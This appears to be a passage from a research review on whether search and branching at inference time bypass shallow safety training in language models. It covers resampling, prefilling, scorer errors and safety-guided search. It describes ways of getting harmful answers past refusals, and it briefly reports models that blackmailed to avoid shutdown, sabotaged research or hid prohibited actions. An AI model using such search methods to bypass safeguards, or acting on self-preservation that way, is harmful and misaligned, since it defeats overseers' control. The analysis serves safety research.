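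The largest assumption is that the scorer always keeps a passing sample when there is one. If the scorer chose at random, the search's success rate would fall from 68% to 0.1%, the same as for a single ordinary answer. If it chose a passing sample 80% of the time when there was one, the success rate would be 35%.

Small scoring errors can also add up over a long answer. In one example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the proposer writes random strings using three letters, and the aim is to avoid one of those letters. The scorer slightly overrates prefixes that end in one of the two allowed letters. Each error is harmless by itself, but the distortion in the final strings grows with the square root of their length. In another example, the scorer's information is correct but arrives one step late. Every candidate for the current step therefore gets the same score, and step-by-step sampling does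 no better than the proposer alone. A similar delay could occur with a harmful request if only later text shows whether an opening leads to an actual answer.

Both papers propose backtracking, in which the program sometimes erases recent text and tries again. Botta and colleagues' method erases the last few tokens when the score is poor. Rohatgi and colleagues let the program move back and forth along the tree at random, with probabilities that depend on the scorer and the proposer. They prove that this stops the distortion from growing with length for a broad class of scorer errors. Backtracking also lets a search retry an early step that it sampled badly, which relaxes the hard limit.

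### What this means for shallow and deep training

If safety training acts mainly on the opening of an answer, resampling the opening is enough to get past most of it. When Qi and colleagues supplied 40-token openings, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to give harmful answers 57% of the time. If openings the model wrote itself led to harm as often, and continuations were independent, three continuations of one opening would include a harmful answer 92% of the time. Searching over later steps would then add little. Branching at each step matters most when safety training acts at several depths, because answers sampled whole rarely get past every barrier.

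Search also reverses the earlier comparison between model A, which resists only by giving the first token a one-in-a-million probability, and model B, which gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.87. Prefilling defeats model A far more easily than model B, but sampling model A's first token 300 times succeeds only 0.03% of the time. Sampling three candidates for each of model B's 100 tokens also takes 300 samples, and it succeeds 80% of the time if the scorer recognizes the right token at every position.

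No realistic scorer could judge single tokens that well, so the 80% figure greatly overstates the danger to model B. But weak resistance spread over an answer protects less against branching than against prefilling, because a search can overcome many small barriers one at a time. To resist both, a model needs high barriers at several depths. If there are three barriers and samples pass each one only 1% of the time, a search with 20 samples per step succeeds 0.6% of the time, even with a perfect scorer.

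## Whether branching escapes safety training

The case for thinking that search can escape safety training is a short argument with four premises:

1. Safety training changes mainly the opening of an answer.
2. Search reaches partial answers that contain no refusal.
3. From those partial answers, the safety-trained model gives possible next steps nearly the same probabilities as the base model does.
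4. The scorer keeps such branches.

If all four premises hold, search reaches text that safety training hardly influences. The last premise, that the scorer keeps such branches, can hold for some searches and not others, depending on what the scorer rewards. The first three are claims about how language models behave, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### Large changes early, smaller changes later

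The divergence curves for Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B support the first premise, that safety training mainly changes the opening of an answer. The later measurements on Llama-3.1-8B support it more weakly. Even if the premise is true, training can still change the rest of the answer a good deal.

Bach and colleagues measured a late divergence of about 0.5 nats per token on Llama-3.1-8B, which adds up to 10 nats over a 20-token sentence. A typical sentence from the safety-trained model would then be about 22,000 times less likely under the base model. Much of that difference may be tone and formatting. Even so, when a search chooses between whole sentences, two models can be fairly close at each token but not at each step. The third premise therefore needs separate evidence.

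### Looking for harmful answers the model might write

The most systematic test of the second premise is *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, by Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025). This is a different group from the one that wrote *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. For a given model, request and way of sampling tokens, they ask whether there is any harmful answer that the model is reasonably likely to write.

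A fixed cutoff for "reasonably likely" would not work, because any particular long answer is improbable. Lin and colleagues therefore set the cutoff relative to typical answers of the same length:

threshold(n) = ε × average probability of the first n tokens of an answer the model writes

They estimated the average from the model's answers to harmless requests. With ε at 1, a harmful answer counts only if it is at least as probable as this average. In most of their tests ε was 0.0001, so a harmful answer could be up to 10,000 times less probable than the average and still count.

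Lin and colleagues describe this setting as covering harmful answers that may appear once in 10,000 generations, but the definition doesn't imply that frequency. If the average 40-token answer has a probability of one in a trillion, a harmful answer at the threshold is 10,000 times less likely, at one in 10¹⁶, and nobody would ever see that exact wording. Harmful answers as a group could still be common, since the same content can be worded in many ways. A positive result therefore shows that such an answer exists, but not how often users would get one.

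They put 128 harmful requests to eight open models, allowing ten minutes per request. The table shows the share of requests for which each method found a harmful answer. Repeated sampling and beam search could process as many tokens as the guided search did.

| Model | Repeated sampling | Beam search | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 (7B) | 91.4% | 84.4% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 32.0% | 32.8% | 34.4% |
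| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 11.7% | 14.1% | 24.2% |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 14.1% | 14.8% | 21.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 (32B) | 14.1% | 11.7% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 10.9% | 9.4% | 13.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 4.7% | 3.1% | 7.8% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 3.9% | 3.1% | 7.0% |

For six of the eight models, guided search succeeded on only three to five more requests than repeated sampling did. The gains were larger for Qwen 3 (from 18 requests to 27) and the smaller Llama 3.1 (from 15 to 31). Small gains would be expected if most of the resistance lies in a single barrier at the start of the response, since branching later does not help with that barrier. But Lin and colleagues designed their search on the assumption that safety training is shallow, so its results are not an independent test of that assumption.

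Beam search, which keeps the most probable text, did about as well as repeated sampling. So on the requests where it succeeded, a harmful answer was among the more probable texts the model could write. Tests with other thresholds support this. On the smaller Llama 3.1, the search succeeded on 12.5% of requests with ε at 1, 24.2% at the usual setting of 0.0001, and 31.3% at 0.00000001. About half of the successes at the usual setting therefore needed no unusually improbable text.

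The search can succeed without avoiding a refusal. Lin and colleagues note that models often refuse at first and comply later, and their search kept such answers. In one example, a model declined to deny climate science and then wrote the requested misinformation as a "sample". The second premise, as worded, does not cover these cases.

The results also depend on the quality of the scorer. In a development test on Llama 2, the success rate ranged from 35% with a simple word filter to 70% with the best of five language-model judges. Based on the percentages, this test appears to have used only about 20 requests. It is unclear why the rates are so far above the 7.0% in the main test, so the difference between scorers is more informative than the rates themselves. Some of that difference may also come from judges counting different answers as harmful.

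### Sampling rules can close off branches

Software that runs a language model usually removes some improbable tokens before it picks one, and the rule it uses affects which branches a search can reach. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, even if some of them are very improbable.

The sampling rule can prevent a search from ever reaching openings that the model gives a low but nonzero probability. Suppose a model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 95%. With p at 0.9, top-p sampling keeps only that word, so no amount of sampling will produce a different opening. With top-k sampling and k above 1, other openings remain possible.

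Lin and colleagues found that the search's success rate depended heavily on the sampling rule. On the smaller Llama 3.1, the search succeeded on 24.2% of requests under the default rule, a form of top-p sampling, and on more than 90% under every top-k setting they tried. For 30 of the 128 requests, the search failed under the default rule but succeeded under the alternatives.

The simpler explanation is that the default sampling rule removes improbable openings that the other rules leave in, although the suggestion that safety training overfitted to the default rule may also be right. A model whose training had nothing to do with sampling rules would show the same pattern if that training left some probability on openings other than a refusal.

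Some safety training resists the search much better. Lin and colleagues also tested a model that had been through latent adversarial training, in which trainers disturb a model's internal representations and teach it to behave safely anyway. The search found no harmful answers under the default rule, and under top-k sampling it found them for only three of 128 requests (2.3%). They conclude that this training works at different depths in an answer. The result is evidence that the argument's premises hold only for some training methods.

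### What a failed search rules out

When the search found no harmful answer, it had either run out of time or checked everything above the threshold. On the smaller Llama 3.1, it succeeded on 24.2% of requests, ran out of time on 69.5%, and completed the check without finding a harmful answer on only 6.3%, or eight requests. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it ran out of time on 41.4% and completed the check without finding a harmful answer on 45.3%, or 58 requests. Differences in success rate between models can therefore reflect how much of each model's possible answers the search covered.

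The search runs out of time because there are so many possible answers. The smaller model had an average of 2.33 possible tokens at each step, and the search got about 23 tokens deep. If every step had exactly that many options, there would be about 280 million paths of that length. The larger model had an average of 1.77 options and the search got about 17 tokens deep, which would give about 16,000 paths.

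A completed check can also miss a high total probability of harmful answers, because the threshold applies to each answer separately. Suppose that for some length the average answer has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, which puts the threshold at 10⁻¹⁴. Suppose also that 1% of the model's answers are harmful, spread evenly over 10¹³ different wordings. Each wording then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, which is below the threshold, so the check correctly finds nothing. Lin and colleagues suggest that companies could use their method to prove that no harmful answers exist above a given probability, but such a proof would cover each wording separately and not the total probability of a harmful answer, which is what users care about.

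Lin and colleagues call the method a tool for finding failures, not for proving safety. Its success rates are best read as minimums for a given sampling rule and judge.

### Getting past the opening by sampling alone

A simple search can find a harmful answer if ordinary sampling already produces one. Qi and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-Chat answer each unchanged HEx-PHI request under many different sampling settings and kept the most harmful answer. The attack success rate was 54.9% on these requests and 84.3% on a second set of harmful requests.

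These rates are based on the worst of many answers, so they can be far higher than the rate for a single try. Qi and colleagues attribute them to shallow alignment, but the experiment did not separate answers that complied from the start from those that began to refuse and then complied.

Three groups have tested how often sampling alone gets harmful answers from the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Lin and colleagues got them for 3.9% of requests, Qi and colleagues for 54.9% and Chouldechova and colleagues for 83%. The results support the premise that sampling can reach harmful answers on some requests, but they give no usable estimate of how many because the groups used different requests, judges and sampling rules.

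Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2025) found in *Less Diverse, Less Safe* that best-of-n and Monte Carlo tree search return harmful answers more often when someone alters the request to make the candidate answers more alike, although their alterations also pushed the candidates toward compliance.

### How close the two models have to be

If a safety-trained model and its base model gave identical probabilities after some partial answer, a search continuing from there would give the same results on average with either model as its proposer, so safety training would have no influence from that point on. In practice the probabilities are at best close, so the third premise depends on how much a small difference matters.

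A standard result called Pinsker's inequality gives a limit. The chance of any outcome, such as a harmful final answer, can differ between the two searches by at most

√(D / 2)

where D is the divergence added up over all the text the search generates, including the branches it discards.

If the late divergence were only 0.001 nats per token, D would be 0.1 for a single continuation of 100 tokens, and the chance of a harmful answer could differ by at most 22 percentage points. For a search that generates 60 such continuations, D would be 6 and the formula would give 1.7, which sets no limit because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. Bach and colleagues measured a late divergence 500 times larger than this. Low divergence per token therefore cannot establish that safety training has little influence on the result of a search.

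The influence may still be small, depending largely on what the remaining difference is. In an earlier example, the safety-trained model had a 2% chance of breaking off into a refusal at each token and the base model a 0.01% chance. If this is the only difference between them, 13% of the safety-trained model's continuations reach 100 tokens without a refusal, compared with 99% of the base model's. But the continuations that do so have the same distribution for both models.

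A search that discards refusals would therefore return what it would have returned with the base model. It would need about seven and a half times as many samples if it wrote 100 tokens before each check. If it checked every ten tokens, 82% of continuations would pass each check, and it would need only about a fifth more samples. In this case the argument's conclusion is true, even though the two models differ measurably at every token, contrary to the third premise.

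Discarding refusals would not undo every effect of safety training. If training also made the model vaguer about dangerous details when it complies, that vagueness would remain, and removing it would require a scorer that rewards dangerous detail. A divergence curve cannot distinguish this vagueness from a tendency to break off an answer, although search affects the two very differently.

### Text that the search itself produces

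Qi and colleagues measured divergence along answers from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. In a search, the proposer generates the branches and the scorer filters them, so the divergence along those branches could be higher or lower than what they measured.

G. and Lindsey found that chat models, unlike a base model, are more certain of the next token in their own writing than in other text. If chat training makes a model more certain mainly when it continues its own text, the model probably differs more from its base model on that text. However, those experiments used harmless prompts, and extra certainty does not make a model safer.

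The divergence could also be lower, because a search gets past the opening most easily on requests where the model's refusals are weak. Safety training may have changed the model little on those requests, both at the opening and later. If so, an average over all the requests in a benchmark, with an opening supplied for each, would overstate the influence of training on the branches that a search reaches.

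### Being close to the base model is not the same as being harmful

Even if the third premise is true, it follows only that the model continues much as its base model would. A base model usually continues the first lines of a harmful answer with more harmful text, but it continues a half-finished geometry proof with more geometry. The argument's conclusion concerns the influence of safety training, and whether the text is harmful depends on the partial answer and on what the base model learned.

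Developers can change what a base model learned. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why some Claude models behaved badly as agents in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They attribute this to a model's tendency to fall back on its pretraining in situations that its safety training barely covered. This resembles shallow safety alignment, but the weakness appears in unfamiliar situations rather than late in an answer.

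To test the explanation, researchers trained a base model further on invented documents, including stories about AI systems that behave well, and then gave it generic chat training. The stories were not about blackmail, but with a large enough set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. If the explanation is right, a search that got past later safety training might still reach text that this earlier stage had improved.

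Other evidence on such documents is mixed. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical later training can adopt different values depending on which documents they were trained on first. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a model that scored about the same on realistic chat and agent tests whether it was trained on documents about well-behaved AI or badly behaved AI. The two studies used different models, documents and tests, so their results do not strictly conflict, but they make it risky to rely on the base model being harmless.

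### Refusal is only one thing that training teaches

Most searches run on ordinary tasks, such as solving a math problem or fixing a program. A safety-trained model does not refuse these, even in its first token, so the second premise is true without any search. But the evidence for the first premise comes from harmful requests and may not apply to ordinary tasks.

In an ordinary task, safety depends on other habits. The model should report honestly what it has checked, stay within its permissions and avoid harming other people. These choices can come up at any point. For example, the model might claim in the last sentence of a report on a finished program that all the tests passed when it never ran them.

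Training might spread these habits more evenly across a response than it spreads refusal. On Young's account, a position contributes to training when the choice of token there still affects the outcome, so the last sentence contributes if the reward depends on whether it is true. This is a prediction from the theory, and it holds only if the reward model detects a false claim there.

Kutasov and colleagues provide some evidence that trained behavior can generalize to situations unlike those in training. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. They then tested the model as an agent with tools, facing dilemmas of its own where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The rate of bad behavior fell from 22% to nearly zero, although the training data contained no tools and no dilemmas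 for the model itself.

Training on cases much closer to the test was less efficient. About 10,000 examples in which the model did the right thing lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed good reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger dataset lowered it to about 1%. Training on the advice conversations matched that result with about 1/28 as much text. It also did better on a separate automated audit, where Kutasov and colleagues found that training on the test-like cases had not helped.

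In these tests the harmful act comes after the model has read messages and considered what to do, so the training must have affected more than whether the model opens with a refusal. But it may have done so by changing an early decision, such as how the model starts weighing its options. If so, a search that branched after that decision could still avoid much of the training's effect.

Lindsey (2026), writing for another team at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less optimistic. Lindsey says that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions recent cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up prohibited actions.

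The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that some training failed to generalize, and they presented the advice conversations as a surprising success. In their tests, Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name, which shows how narrow the effect of earlier training could be. A search might shift the context in a similar way if some of its branches are written as fiction or in a different character's voice.

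Neither source establishes what happens in a search. Kutasov and colleagues tested how models behave when they act normally but did not measure divergence token by token, and Lindsey's post sets out research priorities and reports no experiment. Good behavior in new situations is some reason to expect good behavior on unusual branches. But a search can try many branches and keep the worst one, so a near-zero failure rate on single attempts does not guarantee a low rate in a search.

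### How to test the argument directly

Lin and colleagues came close to testing the first half of the argument, but they designed their search to find harmful text and did not measure divergence from a base model. A direct test would be a tree search on ordinary tasks with a safety-trained proposer. At every branch, kept or dropped, researchers would record how far the proposer's probabilities for the next step differ from the base model's.

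They could then switch proposers partway through, so that the safety-trained model writes the opening and a comparison model writes the later steps, with the same scorer throughout. If the switch did not make harmful or dishonest steps more common, safety training would have had no detectable effect on those steps beyond the opening.

A model with the same training in chat and problem solving but no safety examples would be a fairer comparison than a base model. A base model is also worse at following instructions, and its branches might fail for that reason alone. Companies that train their own models could make a version without the safety examples. Outside researchers could do the same with a small open model, but the result might not carry over to the much larger models that people now use as agents.

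## What the search rewards

The people who build a search choose its scorer, and whether the search keeps branches without a refusal depends on that choice. If the scorer rewards only completing the task, a refusal gets a low score and the search drops it. With the same proposer, a scorer that penalizes harm scores a refusal above a harmful answer, so the search keeps the refusal.

If the earlier 57% rate for Llama-2-7B-Chat after a 40-token harmful opening applied to every request, at least one of five independent continuations would be harmful 98.5% of the time, but all five would be harmful only 6% of the time (0.57⁵). With a perfect scorer, the search would therefore nearly always find the kind of continuation it rewarded, whether harmful or harmless.

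A search that avoids harm needs safe continuations to choose from, and shallow safety alignment makes them rare late in an answer. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, Gemma-2-9B refused in only 0.4% of AdvBench cases. At that rate, 100 continuations would include at least one refusal about a third of the time.

### Combining helpfulness and safety in one reward

A reward for plain helpfulness can favor harmful detail. If someone asks how to commit a crime, detailed instructions do more of what the user asked than a refusal does, and a scorer that measures only this will prefer them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, designed a reward for tree search that avoids this problem. It gives each finished answer a helpfulness score H and a safety score S, both between −1 and 1, with S positive for safe answers and negative for unsafe ones. The reward is

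R = S × H + 2S

This equals S × (H + 2). Since H + 2 is at least 1, safe answers always get a positive reward and unsafe answers a negative one. Helpfulness raises the reward for a safe answer and lowers it for an unsafe one. The invented scores below illustrate this.

| Answer to a harmful request | H | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed harmful instructions | 1.0 | −1 | −3.0 |
| Vague harmful answer | 0.2 | −1 | −2.2 |
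| Plain refusal | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Refusal with a safe alternative | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

Ranked by H alone, the detailed instructions come first and the plain refusal last. Ranked by R, the detailed instructions come last.

The formula also tolerates some scoring errors. In this example, the harmful instructions would need a safety score above 0.5 to beat the plain refusal, so the refusal would still rank higher if the scorer wrongly rated the instructions as barely safe.

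Zhang and colleagues used the search mainly to produce training data. The model rated its own answers, and the search passed these ratings back as rewards to the reasoning steps behind each answer. DPO then trained the model on pairs of better and worse steps. The trained version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.88 for safe behavior on a test with disguised harmful requests. Also searching when answering, with a scorer trained on the same search trees, raised the score to 0.94. However, a model that rates its own answers may miss the same harms when scoring as when answering.

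### Keeping a safety budget

A simpler way to combine the two goals is to add helpfulness and a weighted penalty for harm, but then enough helpfulness can outweigh some harm. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, used a fixed limit instead. Their method, InferenceGuard, starts each answer with a safety budget and subtracts a harm cost as the answer grows. Leaving aside a small discount factor, the rule is

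remaining budget = previous budget − harm cost of the new text

An answer that uses up its budget gets a large penalty, however helpful it is.

InferenceGuard is a form of beam search that extends answers in blocks of 32 tokens, scores the extensions and keeps the best quarter. If none is acceptable, it samples again, excluding the tokens that the failed extensions used at the same positions. This pushes the proposer toward continuations it would otherwise rarely write. One version also trains a small critic network to predict from the model's internal state whether the budget will last to the end of the answer.

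Ji and colleagues tested several searches on Alpaca-7B, a chat model without safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, a safety-trained model. The table shows the share of answers that stayed within the budget, along with the average helpfulness score on Alpaca. The token-by-token searches also give some weight to the proposer's own probabilities.

| Method | Safe, Alpaca | Safe, Beaver | Helpfulness, Alpaca |
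|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 29.5% | 75.9% | 6.15 |
| Token-by-token search for helpfulness | 28.2% | 78.5% | 6.74 |
| Token-by-token search against harm | 81.6% | 98.4% | 0.19 |
| Beam search, weighted sum | 50.2% | 87.4% | 6.58 |
| Beam search, safety budget | 58.9% | 97.4% | 8.29 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% | 100% | 6.81 |

Changing the scorer in the token-by-token search while keeping the same proposer raised Alpaca's safety rate from 28.2% to 81.6%. But the search against harm produced mostly very short answers, which can score as safe even when they contain almost nothing, and the published examples are barely coherent.

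Searching for helpfulness hardly changed the safety rate of either model, so a helpfulness scorer does not always discard safe answers. This may be because reward models are trained on human comparisons, and people may prefer a refusal to a harmful answer. A program that only checks whether a task is finished would not score a refusal above a harmful answer.

Safety training still made a large difference during the search. Under beam search with a safety budget, 58.9% of Alpaca's answers were safe, compared with 97.4% of Beaver's. The models wrote their answers from the beginning, so much of this difference may come from how the answers open.

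The word "surely" in the paper's title refers to a theorem. If exceeding the budget has infinite cost, then any method with a finite average cost exceeds it with probability zero. The theorem does not guarantee that a beam search will find such a method, and it defines safety by the cost model. Ji and colleagues used that same model to guide the search and to measure the results. The 100% therefore means that every answer satisfied the cost model, and an independent judge might still have found some of them harmful. They did not test attacks. On Alpaca, InferenceGuard with the critic took about 71 seconds per answer, compared with about one second for ordinary sampling.

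### The cost of checking every branch

Safety search has also been tested against prefilling. In *Saffron-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a safety-trained Llama 3 8B ten tokens of a harmful answer, then used different searches, each with the same computing budget, to generate up to 32 more. The table shows attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests, the second based on HEx-PHI.

| Method | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
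|---|---|---|
| No search | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-n | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| Saffron-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

Beam search and tree search did worse than best-of-n because they used so much of the budget on scoring. An ordinary scorer must run once for every candidate token. Saffron-1's scorer reads the text so far and rates all possible next tokens in one run, much as a language model computes all their probabilities at once. Qiu and colleagues built it by further training Llama Guard 3 1B, a small safety classifier, on four million token-level scores that the original classifier had produced.

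They also suggest that tree search struggles because safety questions have no fixed answer, so a majority vote can't choose among the samples. This doesn't explain why best-of-n does better, since best-of-n doesn't use a vote here either.

Qiu and colleagues argue that exploring more branches makes a safety search less efficient. When beam search tried four candidates per step instead of two, attack success fell from 78.1% to 56.2%, but computation rose from 122 to 320 trillion operations. Their measure of efficiency is

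log(computing limit / computing used) / attack success rate

With the chosen limit of 500 trillion operations, efficiency falls from 1.8 to 0.8. With a limit of 5,000 trillion, it would rise slightly, from 4.75 to 4.89, so the conclusion depends on the limit. The direct comparison under equal computing budgets is better evidence that the computation used for scoring matters.

Widening Saffron-1's search lowered attack success on the HEx-PHI requests from 82.7% at width 1 to 55.8% at width 8 and 33.6% at width 64. A safety-trained model that usually continues a harmful opening can therefore still produce enough safe continuations for a search to find. The answers were too short for the test to detect harm that came later.

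In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built the scorer into the language model by inserting a special tag into harmful passages during pretraining, so that the model learned to predict the tag near harmful text. Their Safe Beam Search then drops beams that are likely to lead to the tag. Earlier experiments found that models can often detect harmful text without this affecting what they write next, and the tag lets the search use that detection.

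The attack success rate of their models fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, but they also filtered the pretraining data, rewrote harmful pages as educational text and added examples of refusals. The figure therefore does not show how much the search contributed.

### Separating the proposer from the search

AlignBeam, a method from Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), comes closest to testing the proposer and the search separately. It is meant for models that rarely refuse, such as base models or chat models weakened by training on medical or financial text. For the first few tokens of an answer, it mixes the model's next-token probabilities with those of a small safety-trained model, called the anchor:

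p_mixed = α × p_anchor + (1 − α) × p_model

α is usually 0.5. The two models may divide text into different tokens, so the program converts the anchor's 50 most likely tokens to text and matches them to the other model's tokens. It starts three answers with the three most likely first tokens and extends each with mixed probabilities, usually to six tokens. The original model then finishes all three answers by itself, and a small judge model picks the safest.

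On the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the share of AdvBench answers containing a stock refusal phrase from 17.5% to 94.4%. The share that a judge model rated harmless rose less, from 52.5% to 98.3%, because the base model often wrote incoherent text that neither refused nor helped.

To find out where the gain came from, Chawla and colleagues replaced the safety-trained anchor with its base model and changed nothing else. Refusals still rose by about 25 to 52 percentage points, depending on the test. The safety-trained anchor added about 25 more. Chawla and colleagues conclude that beam search and the anchor's safety training each supply roughly half the gain. At the upper end of the range, the search's share would be closer to two thirds.

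With the search and judge unchanged, safety training in one of the two models used to generate proposals made refusals considerably more common. The proposer's training can therefore still affect the result when a search chooses among its outputs. But the anchor acted only on the opening, so the experiment doesn't show whether safety training affects later branches.

Beam search's contribution is less certain, because the base anchor may have supplied some refusals itself. Qwen3-8B-Base, a newer pretrained model from the same family as the anchor, refused 91.9% of AdvBench requests on its own. Chawla and colleagues' other tests also suggest a smaller role for search. Choosing among three openings, with no further mixed tokens, raised refusals on AdvBench only from 17.5% to 30.4%. Adding three mixed tokens raised them to 92.7%. Removing the judge and following a single answer left refusals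 of harmful requests unchanged or slightly higher. The judge mainly prevented unnecessary refusals of harmless requests.

The large effect of three mixed tokens fits the finding that base models tend to continue a refusal once it has begun. One exception was a model trained for mathematics, which wrote six tokens of refusal and then gave the harmful answer, so it needed 20 mixed tokens. The effect was also small on longer requests that disguised their purpose, where the average refusal rate across five models rose only from 19.5% to 21.0%. Chawla and colleagues attribute this partly to harm that appears after the mixed opening.

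### Why wider search can make answers worse

A search that compares many candidates tends to favor those whose scores are too high by chance. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, calculated the size of this effect for n candidates, only one of which is correct. The correct one is better by an amount Δ, and the scorer adds a random error with standard deviation σ to every score. The highest score among the wrong candidates exceeds their true quality by roughly

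σ × √(2 × ln(n − 1))

The search can be misled when this bonus is larger than Δ. Setting the two equal gives a limit on the number of candidates:

n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

The limit is about 2.6 candidates when Δ equals σ and about 91 when Δ is three times σ. A modest improvement in the scorer can therefore allow a much wider search.

Dalal and colleagues tested this on 5,975 questions in mathematics, science, medicine and logic. They compared two scorers, the model's own confidence in its text and a separately trained model that judges each reasoning step. The table shows the share of correct answers with a single sample and with a beam of four.

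| Model | Own confidence, 1 → 4 | Trained scorer, 1 → 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% → 71.4% | 71.7% → 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% → 54.3% | 59.2% → 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% → 38.5% | 42.3% → 51.2% |

The trained scorer worked better for every model. Its accuracy was highest at the widest beam tested, so the experiment did not reach a width beyond which accuracy fell. With confidence as the scorer, the two declines are at most about 1.5 times their standard errors. In one subject, the top two scores were very close in 44% of choices, which suggests that the confidence scorer was often close to guessing.

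The theory doesn't fully explain why a search can be less accurate than a single sample. With 16 candidates and Δ equal to σ, which is far beyond the limit, the correct candidate still gets the highest score about 26% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick. Random error makes choosing the highest score less reliable, but still better than picking at random. For a search to do worse than a single sample, the scorer probably has to prefer some kinds of wrong answer, such as fluent ones, or make larger errors on them.

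When a wider search does worse, the cause can also be the search rule, so the decline doesn't prove that the scorer is bad. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) found that AlphaZero-style search became less accurate on math problems and the Game of 24 as its budget grew. After they changed how the search divided its visits among branches, without changing the language model or its training, accuracy rose with the budget again.

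### Scorers on unusual branches

Scorers learn from examples, and a search can produce text unlike any of them. Saffron-1 has a simple version of this problem because some tokens, including many from languages other than English, never appeared in its scorer's training data. Qiu and colleagues showed that training never corrects part of the score for such a token, so the search excludes these tokens. Excluding them does not help with unusual combinations of familiar tokens.

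One possible remedy is a second model that predicts when the scorer is unreliable. *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* (2026) tested this on reasoning tasks, with a search that tried more continuations where the predicted uncertainty was high. The second model worked well on new examples similar to its training data but did not improve the search. Results matched ordinary beam search for models trained to follow instructions, but were consistently worse as the search grew for models trained with automatically checked rewards. The paper suggests that the second model fails on the same unusual branches as the scorer.

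Song, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, report a better result with a different method. They run the scorer several times with random parts of the network switched off and treat disagreement between runs as a sign of uncertainty. A separate controller, trained by reinforcement learning, decides where to spend more computation. Both studies found that scorers are unreliable on unfamiliar reasoning, but Song, Ma and colleagues report that their method reduces the damage. The different results suggest that success depends on how a system estimates uncertainty.

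### What this implies for a safety scorer

These studies of scorer errors used reasoning tasks, so applying their findings to safety is an inference. A search for safe answers should tend to select harmful ones that its scorer wrongly rates as safe. Suppose a program returns a fixed refusal unless at least one branch passes the scorer, and the scorer wrongly passes 2% of harmful branches. If every branch is harmful and the errors are independent, the program returns a harmful answer 2% of the time with 1 branch, 18% with 10 and 70% with 60.

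The danger is smaller when some branches are safe. If six of the 60 branches are safe and always pass, and the program picks at random among the branches that pass, it returns a harmful answer about 14% of the time. A wide safety search would therefore be most vulnerable late in a harmful answer, where a model with shallow safety alignment rarely produces a safe continuation. Saffron-1's results up to width 64 show no such reversal, but its searches began only ten tokens into a harmful answer.

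In a search for harmful answers, the scorer would tend to select text that looks harmful but is useless, like the half-compliant answers that automated judges misclassify.

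## Branching inside reasoning and agent actions

A reasoning model writes a long passage of reasoning, called a trace, before it answers. An agent also acts, for example by searching the web, and reads the results before its next step. Whether such a model refuses could be determined in the first sentence of the trace, in any later sentence, at the start of the answer or at each new action. How much a search gains by branching partway depends on whether the refusal has already been determined by then.

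Some experiments on this question continue a single trace from a given point, others sample many traces without choosing among them, and a few build a tree in which a scorer picks which steps to continue from. The same model can give very different results in each case. For example, suppose 5% of a model's traces open in a way that favors compliance, and 90% of answers are harmful after such an opening, compared with 1% after any other.

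- Continuing one trace that has a compliant opening gives a harmful answer 90% of the time.
- If the model writes 20 traces from the start, at least one ends in a harmful answer 67% of the time.
- A tree that samples 20 openings, keeps one and continues it once gives a harmful answer 58% of the time if the scorer prefers compliant openings, and 1% of the time if it prefers the others.

### Unsafe reasoning states

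*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an unsafe reasoning state as a partial trace from which an unsafe completion is highly likely. In Young's terms, expected harm is high at that point, even if the text so far is harmless. Whether a trace is unsafe depends on the model as well as the text, because one model may recover from a trace that leads another to a harmful answer.

In practice, Zhang and colleagues detect these states with a guard model, a classifier that labels each token of a trace based on the text so far. A trace counts as unsafe once the guard flags two tokens in a row. They checked the guard on 2,935 partial traces, using GPT-4o's judgments as the standard. Of the traces it flagged, 94.2% were unsafe, but it missed 904 unsafe traces, roughly a third of all the unsafe ones. The guard's label also doesn't depend on which model will continue the trace. Sampling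 many continuations from the partial trace and counting the harmful ones would follow the definition more closely but take far more compute.

### Resampling a trace sentence by sentence

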